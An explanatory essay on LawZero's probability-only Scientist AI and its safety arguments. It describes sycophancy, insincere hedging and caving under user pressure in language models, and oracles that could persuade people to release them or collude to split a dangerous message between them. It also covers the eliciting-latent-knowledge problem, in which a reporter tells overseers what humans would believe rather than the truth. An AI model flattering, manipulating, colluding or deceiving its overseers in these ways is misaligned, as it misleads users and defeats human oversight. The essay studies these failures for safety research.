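# Probabilities instead of prose: does restricting an AI's answers keep out imitated human behavior?

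## Why an AI might answer with a probability instead of a sentence

A chatbot answers a question in sentences. Some AI researchers propose a narrower system that takes a proposition (a statement about the world that is either true or false) and returns only the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. LawZero is a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, and the Scientist AI is its main project. One aim of the design is to keep out the flattery, evasion and salesmanship that today's chatbots learn from people.

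### How language models acquire human habits

A language model starts out as a program for continuing text. Its developers take a large body of human writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust the program until it gives a high probability to the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word) that the human author wrote. The program learns a good deal of chemistry this way, because it is hard to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook without knowing some. It also learns social habits, such as continuing a thank-you letter with praise or answering a worried forum post with reassurance. Training reinforces both in the same way, because both help to predict the next word.

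*AI Safety* (2026) points out that internet documents mix factual observations with claims, preferences, requests and attempts at persuasion. They also contain many mistakes, and a model that gets better at imitating human text also gets better at imitating those mistakes. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from the time of GPT-3, tested whether models repeat popular misconceptions. According to a summary by Evans, one of its creators, they did, and the larger models did worse.

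Imitated behavior here means the habits of human speakers that a model reproduces because it learned from their text. Sycophancy, the most studied of these habits, means shifting an answer toward what the listener believes or wants by more than the evidence supports. For example, a model is sycophantic if it names Canberra when a user asks for the capital of Australia but agrees with a user who writes "It's Sydney, isn't it?" A listener's opinion can itself be evidence, so adjusting an answer toward it isn't always sycophantic. If a cardiologist doubts an answer about the heart, a sensible reasoner adjusts it a little.

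Evasive hedging means expressing more doubt than one has, for instance to avoid blame or disagreement. For example, a model might tell a user who skipped a sister's wedding over a parking dispute that every family is different, even though it would call the same conduct unreasonable in a stranger. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) measured almost exactly this gap by giving seven language models the same Reddit material, presented either as a third party's account or as the user's own disclosure. The models softened or withheld criticism when the material was presented as the user's own, often by giving non-committal replies, and did so more when the user seemed lonely or distressed. Because the same model gave a firmer judgment of the same facts in the third-party version, the comparison shows that the doubt was not sincere in any ordinary sense,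 though it does not show where the habit came from.

Persuasion means choosing words to change what a listener believes or does, whether or not the words inform. For example, when a user asks if an extended warranty is worth buying, an AI might open with a story about a ruined laptop and leave out the failure rate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Scientist AI at length, lists persuasion and deception among the skills that an AI could learn from human behavior or develop through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.

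### Training on approval is a separate cause

An AI's tendency to agree with people can come from training on human approval as well as from imitation. Developers usually add this training after the text-prediction stage. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and the developers adjust the model toward answers with a high predicted score, or reward. If raters tend to like agreement, the model becomes more likely to agree, whatever text it was first trained on.

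Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when approval training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for approval training.) In their idealized account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and the multiplier averages 2 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, the agreeing share rises to 0.4 out of 1.2, or one third. Sycophancy grows exactly when the average multiplier is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections.

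The formula also implies that approval training would have nothing to amplify in a model that never agreed with the false belief, because the size of the shift depends on the product of the two starting shares, here 0.2 × 0.8. On this account, imitation may supply some of the initial agreement that approval training then amplifies.

Experiments suggest that the two causes also produce somewhat different behavior. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of openly available models from five families, including "base" versions trained only on text prediction. They put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured the probability of B. It rose in every base model, and it rose further when the sentence credited a professor than when it credited a stranger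 who is usually wrong. So models defer to claims in the prompt before raters are involved in training. But some of the rise reflects something simpler than deference, because mentioning option B without endorsing it produced between half and all of the effect of crediting a professor.

Caving under protest, by contrast, appeared mainly after later training. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answer. Every version with later training gave it up more often than its base did, and on the questions where the models had been least sure, the released versions abandoned more than half of their correct answers. The main tests used fairly small models and only two turns of conversation, and one of the base models stopped giving usable answers in the second turn. The pattern is still clear enough to matter for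 design, because cleaning up the text would not remove the caving that comes from approval training, or vice versa. The Scientist AI has a separate measure against each problem.

### From raw text to a marked record

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the current form of the design. It begins with the training data. Before any learning takes place, a program converts raw sources into statements that are definitely true or false. The authors call this "epistemic contextualization". (Bengio used an earlier name, "truthification pipeline", in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.)

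Most text is recorded in the data as a communication act, which states that someone said something and gives the source, place and date, but not whether what they said is true. This format works even for a greeting, since "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" must be one or the other. A smaller part of the data is written in factual syntax, which marks a proposition as a claim about the world rather than something somebody said. For observed data, the paper reserves factual syntax for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements.

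The paper gives the example of the Flat Earth Society, which stated in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². An ordinary language model trained on that page learns, among other things, to produce such sentences in similar contexts. The Scientist AI's data would record only that the Society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025, which is true. That the Earth accelerates upward is a separate proposition. It is also written in factual syntax, but as a latent statement, meaning that nobody observed its truth directly and the system must infer it. Bengio and colleagues expect it to receive a negligible probability because it fits badly with most of the other data.

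This arrangement works better for the Flat Earth Society's claims than for ordinary science. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both are conclusions that people drew from many observations and then wrote down, rather than measurements, program outputs or theorems. Elsewhere, the paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, but it also allows the designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning. Someone therefore has to decide which conclusions the Predictor will take as settled, and a mistake in that decision enters the data as truth.

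Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the data-marking step, but they do not yet have a finished algorithm for making these decisions across the whole internet. They expect some errors, and recommend checks on data quality and more abstention where the data are doubtful.

### From the record to a number

The marked data go to the Predictor, a neural network written Q(y | x). It takes a context x and a proposition y and returns an estimate of how probable y is, given x and everything in the data. The quantity it tries to match is the posterior, the probability of a proposition after prior assumptions have been updated on the data. In the paper's notation,

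P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_n is the posterior. The prior might, for example, favor explanations with short descriptions.

Updating a probability means comparing how likely a record would be if the proposition were true with how likely it would be if the proposition were false. Suppose the odds that some effect is real start at 1 to 1,000. A society devoted to the effect publishes a claim that it is real, which it would have done with 90% probability either way. The ratio of the two likelihoods is 1, so the odds don't change. Then an instrument registers the effect, which it does 99% of the time when the effect is real and 1% of the time when it is not. The ratio is 99, and the odds rise to about 1 to 10. The communication-act format keeps the speaker's name because a claim that can greatly change the probability when it comes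 from a careful source may hardly change it when it comes from a careless one.

A good Predictor should also be calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about tomorrow's weather if he announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning. The posterior must also use all the available data. Bengio and colleagues accept that it can still be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are thin. When they call the Predictor "honest", they mean that its answer depends on the prior, the data and the class of models it can consider, and not on the answer's effects.

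The training rules are meant to keep the Predictor from learning to please people, while the data marking is meant to guard against imitation. The training objective reaches its minimum only when Q equals the posterior, and training may not reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers. The paper calls this property consequence-invariance. It rules out approval training, because a rater's approval of an answer is one of that answer's consequences.

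The Predictor can return its probability directly, or it can use an Explainer, a trained generator that proposes latent statements relevant to the question. The Predictor scores these statements, and the system can then show them to the user alongside the probability.

The "Scaffold", ordinary program code around the Predictor, controls what is released. Before releasing a number, it has the Predictor estimate how much this would raise the risk of certain harms compared with giving no answer. If the added risk exceeds a set threshold, the user receives only the symbol "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds the number.

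### Whether the format does the protecting

Restricting an AI's answer to a number between 0 and 1 protects best against persuasion that works through wording, because a number can't contain a compliment or an anecdote. It protects much less against flattery and hedging, because a dishonest number looks the same as an honest one. A system can flatter by returning 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.3, or hedge by returning 0.5 when it has grounds for 0.95.

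Every language model already computes probabilities, but LawZero explains that these describe how a text is likely to continue, not whether a claim in it is true. Yao and colleagues found deference in probabilities of this kind. The user's opinion shifted the probabilities that base models gave to the letters A to D, even though the models wrote no prose. LawZero predicts that its own system would behave differently, because it would treat the words "I believe" simply as a record that somebody wrote them. If that is right, the difference would come from how the system was trained, since another system could give the same kind of number and still defer to the user.

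Any protection a probability-only design offers might come from the restricted output itself or from the training data and objective. Bengio and colleagues base their case on the data and the training procedure. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same propositions, with and without a user's opinion attached, to an ordinary language model restricted to numbers and to a Predictor trained on marked data with the posterior as its target. As an approximation that needs fewer resources, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on marked data with the Scientist AI objective.

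No result of this kind is available yet. The 2026 paper reports no trained system, and LawZero's research page, as of 25 November 2026, lists no experiment with one. The experimental paper on that page instead tests whether existing models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Until then, nearly all the experimental evidence comes from ordinary language models. It can show how flattery or hedging affects a probability, but only tests of a trained Predictor can settle whether marked data and a disinterested objective would prevent this.

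## What a single probability leaves out of an answer

A chatbot's reply to "Will it rain tomorrow?" contains more than an estimate of the chance of rain. If that chance is 70%, the chatbot might say "Probably, so take an umbrella" or "It might, but forecasts are often wrong", which leave different impressions. A system that returns only 0.7 can't vary its answer this way. Bengio and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to expect this restriction to make an AI safer: each query has only one correct probability, and the probability of an event is a different quantity from the probability of a sentence about it.

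### One correct answer to each query

Many sentences report a 70% chance of rain equally accurately, so something other than accuracy must determine which one a model produces. It could be habit, the taste of the people who rated the model's answers, or a goal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how a goal could create a risk in an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If its designers program it to give the answer most likely to come true and leave it a lot of freedom in phrasing, it may choose a phrasing that turns the answer into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

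Bengio and colleagues want to prevent an AI from choosing among equally good answers for their effect on the reader. In their design, every query has one correct probability, given the system's model of the world, and a perfectly trained system can output only that probability.

A number can have a unique best value because there are formulas for scoring it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, rely on proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true expected value. Squared error is one such rule. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who reports q pays an average penalty of

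0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q²,

which comes to 0.21 at q = 0.3, 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.37 at q = 0.7. Shading the number in either direction costs something, as it does under the Scientist AI's more complicated training objective. Nobody has a comparable formula for "It might, but forecasts are often wrong".

The argument has gaps, and Bengio and colleagues point out most of them. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the network's answers will contain errors, and the uniqueness of the optimum doesn't determine which way those errors lean. Some queries also have no correct answer. The probability of y given x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x, so if x is impossible, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and any number satisfies the training objective. A long context can be contradictory simply because it gives two birth dates for the same person. Bengio and colleagues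 worry that a hidden goal could influence the answers that the objective leaves open, and they want to keep inconsistent questions away from the system.

Predictions that change the outcome are harder to screen out. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public sees a prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the public sees a prediction of 6. A public prediction of 10.5 would come exactly true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained the network only on cases in which nobody saw the prediction, and it learned to predict what a company would earn in those cases, which is 6 in this example.

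Some forecasts have more than one self-consistent value even when everybody reads them. Suppose that a bank run has a 5% chance of happening if the published forecast is low and a 90% chance if it is high. Then 0.05 and 0.9 would both turn out to be correct. Bengio and colleagues deal with this in their 2026 paper by requiring a released number q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q̃ is the released answer and "do" means that the system actually releases q. In words, the number must still be the Predictor's estimate after the Predictor has taken the effect of publishing it into account. They accept that several numbers may meet this condition, or none. If there are several, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit, audited criteria, and if there are none it can take a number that comes close. This puts the choice in program code that people can inspect, which is an improvement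 on leaving it to a neural network. It is still a choice, though, and for the bank it matters a great deal.

The unique-answer argument therefore requires a system that doesn't choose between consistent forecasts based on their effects. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that an oracle that doesn't consider the impact of its own predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody yet knows how to make training more likely to produce one. Bengio and colleagues try to do this with consequence-invariance, the rule that training may not reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

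There is one more way to get two numbers for one question, which is to reach the answer by different routes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that the Scientist AI's direct answer should agree with the one it gets by averaging over the Explainer's statements, as the law of total probability requires:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z).

Suppose a system, asked directly, gives rain a 70% chance. It also gives a weather front a 60% chance of arriving, and puts the chance of rain at 90% with the front and 20% without it. Calculating the chance of rain from those figures gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Anyone who can choose between the two methods can therefore choose between 0.70 and 0.62. A true posterior would give the same answer both ways. The Scientist AI's training penalizes such inconsistencies, but Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor's direct answers to be "potentially incoherent".

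### The chance of rain and the chance of a sentence about rain

Their other argument is about what the number measures, because a language model assigns its own probabilities to pieces of text. Suppose a model trained on human conversations is asked "Will it rain tomorrow?" and assigns probabilities to five replies: "yes" 15%, "probably" 30%, "it looks likely" 25%, "I can't say" 20% and "no" 10%.

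These figures don't give the chance of rain. Comparing only "yes" with "no" gives 15 out of 25, or 60%. Counting "probably" and "it looks likely" as further votes for yes gives 70 out of 80, or 88%. Treating each of those two phrases as a 70% chance gives 67%. All three calculations leave out "I can't say", which might mean that the chance is near 50% or that the speaker hasn't seen a forecast. The spread would also shift if people became more guarded when talking about the weather, even if the weather stayed the same.

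Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by attaching probabilities to logical statements. The system can then calculate the probability of an argument from the probabilities of its steps. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Multiplying the probabilities of the argument's words instead gives the probability that someone would write exactly those words, which usually falls as the wording gets longer, even if the claim is the same.

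Wagner and Abend (2026) note in *Express Your Doubts* that researchers often try to repair the text probabilities by grouping sentences with the same meaning and adding up their probabilities. This works for "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but it is unclear which group "probably heads" belongs in.

Even a perfect grouping would leave a deeper confusion, because a language model can be doing one of three jobs. Take a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads:

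- **Predicting text** means estimating how often people would write "heads" at this point. Models tend to favor heads even when the prompt says the coin is fair.
- **Predicting a response** means giving the best single answer. A model that guesses heads every time is right 60% of the time, while one that guesses heads on 60% of tosses is right only 52% of the time. A model with good training for this job should therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads".
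- **Reporting an event probability** means answering "60%".

Wagner and Abend argue that many researchers treat the output of one task as if it came from another. For example, several papers call chatbots overconfident because they produce an answer with a higher probability than its chance of being correct. Wagner and Abend would expect this from a system whose task is to give its best guess. The same confusion can make a hedge look dishonest. If a model consistently produces "I think he was born on March 22, 1958, but not sure", its high probability of writing that sentence doesn't show that it is sure of the date.

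Predicting text introduces its own distortions. Language models have associated bananas with green more than they should, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. In a 2022 survey, about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced this range of opinion would tell one user in ten the same thing with complete confidence. Wagner and Abend say that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give the claim a 10% probability.

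*Certain but not Probable?* (November 2025) tested two language models on scenarios in which the correct probabilities were known from theory. Every answer was valid, but the probabilities the models assigned to their output tokens consistently differed from the theoretical ones.

Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write out its probability, as in "60%", unless developers train a separate probability estimator. They concede that these written probabilities are often badly calibrated, though better than those taken from token probabilities. Their exception covers the Scientist AI, whose Predictor is a dedicated estimator. An ordinary chatbot, however, generates "60%" as text, so the habits that affect its other words can affect this number too.

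### How much an answer can carry

The difference in freedom between a paragraph and a number is easy to calculate. An output with 2ⁿ possible values carries at most n bits of information. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) gives the formula for the raw capacity of a response, which is the number of symbols times the logarithm of the number of symbols available. For an answer of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this comes to

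200 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 3,100 bits.

Nearly all sequences of 200 tokens are gibberish, so the number of usable answers is far smaller than this upper limit, but still enormous.

The Scientist AI releases either "noprediction" or a number strictly between 0 and 1 with B binary digits. There are 2ᴮ − 1 such numbers, so "noprediction" brings the total to 2ᴮ possible outputs, and one answer carries at most B bits. With B = 7, the values lie about 0.8 percentage points apart, which is precise enough for a weather forecast. It would take about 446 such answers to match the capacity of the 200-token reply.

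Seven bits are too few for rare dangers. The smallest value available is 1/128, so a one-in-a-million risk would come out as 0.8%. Expressing it properly takes B = 20, and then about 156 answers carry as many bits as the paragraph. The extra digits also create slack. A 20-bit system has more than 10,000 values within half a percentage point of 0.3, enough to encode about 13 bits, and no user would notice the difference between them. Rounding ordinary probabilities before release, and keeping the fine steps only near 0 and 1, would remove most of this slack.

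If each answer can carry at most B bits, k answers can carry up to kB bits, so the restriction weakens as people use the system more. Bengio and colleagues argue that the right set of queries could in principle recover the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model.

Limiting how much information an answer can carry and having only one correct answer protect against different failures. If training works as intended, the system gives the correct probability and has no freedom to choose another, however many digits the answer has. The limit on information matters if training goes wrong, because it applies no matter what the network has learned.

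### Oracles with short answers

The idea of making an AI safer by shortening its answers is older than the Scientist AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a low-bandwidth oracle. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement, and could give at least one output that would persuade or trick people into releasing it.

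Their remedy is to let the oracle answer only from a list that contains no such output. In the most extreme version, it can say only "yes" or "no", and neither answer is likely to persuade anyone to do anything. For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The approach is attractive because nobody has to know the oracle's goals or read its internal states. The weak point is the estimate, since the designers would have to guess how few words a superhuman persuader needs.

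Safe answers can also add up to an unsafe one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider designers who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless, but who need 10 bits because their question has 1,024 possible answers. The designers might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit from the release that follows. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break down into small parts, so that people can verify each part before they ask for the next. They also want each oracle's reward to depend only on its current answer, so that it gains nothing from a long-term plan.

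People will rarely use a probability-only AI this way. A forecast for 2030 can't be verified before the next query, and a scientist might ask hundreds of related questions in an afternoon. The Predictor has no memory from one query to the next, but this alone wouldn't prevent the problem, because the two oracles in the example don't need a shared memory, only a common interest in escaping. Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on a training process meant to give the Predictor no interest in any outcome. Limiting the length of each answer would add little protection in heavy use.

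A short answer can also have large effects. If an oracle picks the stock that will rise most, investors may buy it and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that here the oracle determines the outcome more than it describes it. They prefer questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. A question about the chance of rain meets this standard, but one about the chance of a bank run doesn't.

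### What happens to tone, praise and other habits of text

Flattery and persuasion in text work through several devices, and a number affects each of them differently.

| Behavior in text | What a number removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Warmth, coldness, an air of authority | Nothing in the number itself |
| Praise | Compliments | Too high a probability for claims the user would like to be true |
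| Vagueness | Elastic phrases such as "a fair chance" | A value too close to 0.5, or a needless refusal |
| Emphasis | Repetition, word order, exclamation marks | A value too close to 0 or 1 |
| Anecdote | The story | Too much weight on a vivid case in the estimate |
| Omission | Nothing | Silence about every related fact |

Tone disappears most completely, because the system can't return 0.15 in a reassuring way. Some readers may find a bare number more authoritative than a sentence, but the system can't adjust that impression for different users, since everyone who gets 0.15 sees the same thing.

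A system that answers only with probabilities can still flatter people by giving numbers that are too high. A novelist who asks a chatbot about her manuscript may hear that her prose is luminous. A number-only system can't compliment her, but if she submits the proposition "This novel will find a publisher within two years", it can return 0.3 when the evidence supports 0.03. The inflated probability may do more harm than the compliment, because she might discount a kind remark but plan her finances around a probability.

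Asking for probabilities instead of prose helps most with vague language. In an example from the 2025 paper, a sports pundit makes deliberately underconfident predictions to protect his credibility in case he is wrong. If he says that a team "should do well", no result can clearly prove him wrong. If he must give a number, he can still say 55% when he believes 80%, but over a few seasons the teams he rated at 55% will win about 80% of their games, so anyone who keeps a record can measure how much he hedges. This works only for large sets of questions with known outcomes. No one can tell from a single cautious election forecast whether the forecaster is hedging or honestly unsure.

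An advocate writing prose can emphasize a point by repeating it or putting it first. An advocate limited to a probability can do the same by saying 0.97 where the evidence supports 0.85. The two figures look close, but the odds rise from about 6 to 1 to about 32 to 1.

A chatbot selling an extended warranty might tell a story about a ruined laptop, but a number-only system can give only the probability of, say, a costly repair within three years. Such stories may still raise the system's estimate if its training data contain more ruined laptops than trouble-free ones and it doesn't correct for this. That would be an ordinary estimation error, since nobody chose the stories to suit the listener.

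Omission is the one persuasive device that gets worse when an answer is restricted to a number. A number-only system can supply the failure rate that the chatbot could leave out, but it omits everything else. Suppose it gives a 0.08 probability of a costly repair. The figure may be accurate, but the user also needs to know what the warranty costs, what it excludes and whether the law already gives buyers similar cover. At least the system didn't choose these omissions to steer the user, since whoever wrote the proposition decided what the answer would be about.

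### What users lose

Much of what the restriction removes is useful. *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, acknowledges that users of the safer designs can't ask whatever they like and "can't have long discussions to clarify terms". Clarification matters even for simple questions. "The Giants will win on Sunday" could refer to a football team in New York or a baseball team in San Francisco. A chatbot can ask which one is meant. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to express this kind of ambiguity as uncertainty, so if one team has a 70% chance of winning and the other 30%, it might return 0.5. The user can't tell from that number that the system was unsure about the question rather than the game.

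A value of 0.5 can mean that the event is as random as a coin toss, or that the system has almost no evidence. The difference matters because more research may help only when evidence is missing. A single probability also doesn't show how large an event will be. A gardener who wants to know how much rain to expect has to ask separately about more than 1 millimeter, more than 5, more than 20 and so on.

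Tone can help people take in an answer without manipulating them. A good doctor who tells a patient that he has a 15% chance of surviving five years chooses her words so that he can absorb the news, but she doesn't change the figure. If a system returns only 0.15, someone else has to choose the words.

Careful design can recover some of the lost usefulness. Armstrong's post describes a funder who must choose among a million AI safety projects and can't simply ask a low-bandwidth oracle for advice. The funder could have the oracle name one team, choose another at random, support both for a year, and reward the oracle if the team it named does better. This yields a useful recommendation from a very short answer, but the funder has to wait a year and pay for a second project.

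The largest loss is that a single probability can't answer questions that don't state a claim, such as "What should I cook tonight?" or "What is wrong with my car?" A mechanic answers the second question by thinking of possible faults and then judging how likely each one is. A system that only returns probabilities can judge how likely it is that the alternator has failed, but only after someone else has suggested the alternator as a possible fault.

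## Whether the number says what is true or what a person would say

Suppose a system that can answer only with numbers is given the statement "The alternator has failed" and returns 0.7. That could be the probability that the alternator has failed, or the probability that an experienced mechanic, given the same symptoms, would say it has. The two probabilities are usually close, because mechanics are usually right about alternators, and the number alone doesn't show which one the system calculated.

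Text probabilities also depend on how people phrase things, but fixing that would not solve this problem. A system could treat every phrasing of a claim alike, score well on every question that mechanics get right, and still be imitating mechanics. It would repeat any mistake they share, with the same confidence.

### Two reporters that pass the same test

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its name and its standard example, the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI runs the vault's machinery and chooses actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show afterward. If a thief is about to hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, an accurate prediction of the video has to take the photograph into account, so the information must be somewhere in the network. The developers would like to obtain it by asking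 the AI.

They therefore train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence.

This could produce two different kinds of reporter. One is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The other is a human simulator, which takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

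| What happens in the vault | Human label for "Is the diamond in the room?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief throws a coat over the camera, and the pedestal is bare when it slips off | No | No | No |
| A thief hangs a perfect photograph in front of the lens and takes the diamond | None in training; viewers would say yes | No | Yes |

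The first three rows are the training set. Both reporters answer all three correctly, so they have the same training loss. They differ only on the photograph, and adding that case to the training set wouldn't help, because the developers would mistakenly label it "yes". The human simulator would then match all four labels and the direct translator only three, so training would favor the simulator.

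Replacing "yes" and "no" with probabilities doesn't help. The direct translator might give 0.01 for the photograph and the human simulator 0.99, but the two would still agree on every case in the training set.

Better labels help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues considered letting the person who planned a theft label it, since she knows what happened even if everyone watching is fooled. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. Such a reporter fails only on tricks that no human understands and therefore no human can label.

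Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized this worry in theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. If the engineer's mistakes during training follow a pattern the AI can learn, every system that performs as well as possible will predict the engineer's verdict rather than whether the code works. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code, training may still produce a system that predicts the verdict, as long as the procedure doesn't favor some systems over others that perform equally well.

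The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. Developers might still get an honest reporter by selecting on something other than its answers, though finding a criterion that works has been hard. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, as a direct translator's should. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a human simulator could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that a viewer would find consistent with the video.

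Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, and name the Scientist AI as an example. (Ward is an author of the 2026 Scientist AI paper as well.)

### What a scoring rule can check

Enough results expose the sports pundit who says 55% when he believes 80%, and a scoring rule also puts a price on his hedging. The squared-error rule from the rain example is known in forecasting as the Brier score, after a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier on checking weather forecasts. If the posterior is p and the system reports q, its expected loss is

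p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Suppose the posterior is 0.9. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A system that hedges by reporting 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.18. The added loss always equals the squared difference between the report and the posterior, (q − p)², so a slight hedge adds little. Reporting 0.85, for example, adds only 0.0025.

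Developers can apply the rule without seeing the posterior, but they need outcomes to score answers against. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from station reports. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, but no one has measured sunshine, so the developers can score an answer about temperature but not one about sunshine. Many questions people care about also have no outcome to score against, such as whether a company's founder knew about a fraud or what a dead politician really intended.

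If the developers use human judgments in place of the missing outcomes, the scoring rule rewards the wrong number. Suppose the evidence supports an awkward claim at 0.9, but only 60% of raters would call it true. Scored against the raters, a report of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, while a report of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, so the formula that penalized the hedge now favors it. A proper scoring rule rewards reporting the probability of whatever event the developers score against. If that event is a rater saying "true", a human simulator gets the best possible score.

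The Scientist AI's training target is the posterior, which doesn't depend on raters and has a definite value even for a proposition that nobody will ever observe. Bengio and colleagues point out that "the posterior probability of this claim is below 0.3" is a mathematical statement about the prior and the data, and so is either true or false. But calculating the posterior exactly is intractable, so the developers can't check the Predictor's answers against it. They need some other reason to expect the answers about unobserved propositions to approach the posterior.

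### The Scientist AI's reply

The first part of the reply is that the data is marked to distinguish "someone said X" from X, so a user can ask about X in the syntax used for facts.

Marking alone would give the Predictor very few examples of factual syntax on topics like history, psychology or politics, because nearly all the data outside mathematics and formal science are communication acts. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer include the claim itself among the latent statements it proposes (Requirement 4.6 of their paper). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of a record stating that a man said the Earth is flat. The Explainer's list must then contain "The Earth is flat", perhaps next to "He belongs to a group that shares this belief". The Predictor must assign each statement a probability,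 which training adjusts according to how well the explanation accounts for the records.

This makes the Predictor assign a number to "The Earth is flat". Bengio and colleagues argue that the number will reflect the shape of the Earth and not what people say about it. They rely on Assumption 4.10, which holds that, with enough data, the models of the world that dominate the posterior will typically give facts a central role in explaining what people say. People's beliefs mostly have causes in the world, and one fact can explain many utterances by people who have never heard of each other. A model without the fact would have to explain what people say in each setting separately.

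A small example shows when this works. Suppose a bridge is closed one day in ten. When it is closed, each of three drivers posts about the closure with a probability of 50%, and when it is open, each posts a false report with a probability of 1%. One day all three post that it is closed. A model that includes the bridge gives this a probability of about

0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125.

A rival model leaves out the bridge and lets the posts explain one another. It gives the first post its overall frequency, 5.9%, and assumes that each of the other drivers copies the previous post half the time:

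0.059 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0148.

The rival does slightly better. Suppose a traffic counter also reads zero, which it does 95% of the time when the bridge is closed and 1% of the time when it is open. The model with the bridge then assigns all the observations together a probability of about 0.0119. Copying among drivers doesn't explain why the counter would agree with them, so the rival can use only the counter's overall frequency of zero readings, 10.4%, and the probability it assigns falls to about 0.0015. This is nearly eight times lower than the probability from the model with the bridge.

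So Assumption 4.10 is most plausible for claims that leave evidence besides what people say. Without the counter, "Drivers think the bridge is closed" would explain the posts just as well as "The bridge is closed." Reports from people who couldn't have copied one another would help, but people can make the same mistake independently. The data may contain little evidence, beyond what people say, about whether the founder knew of a fraud or what the politician intends.

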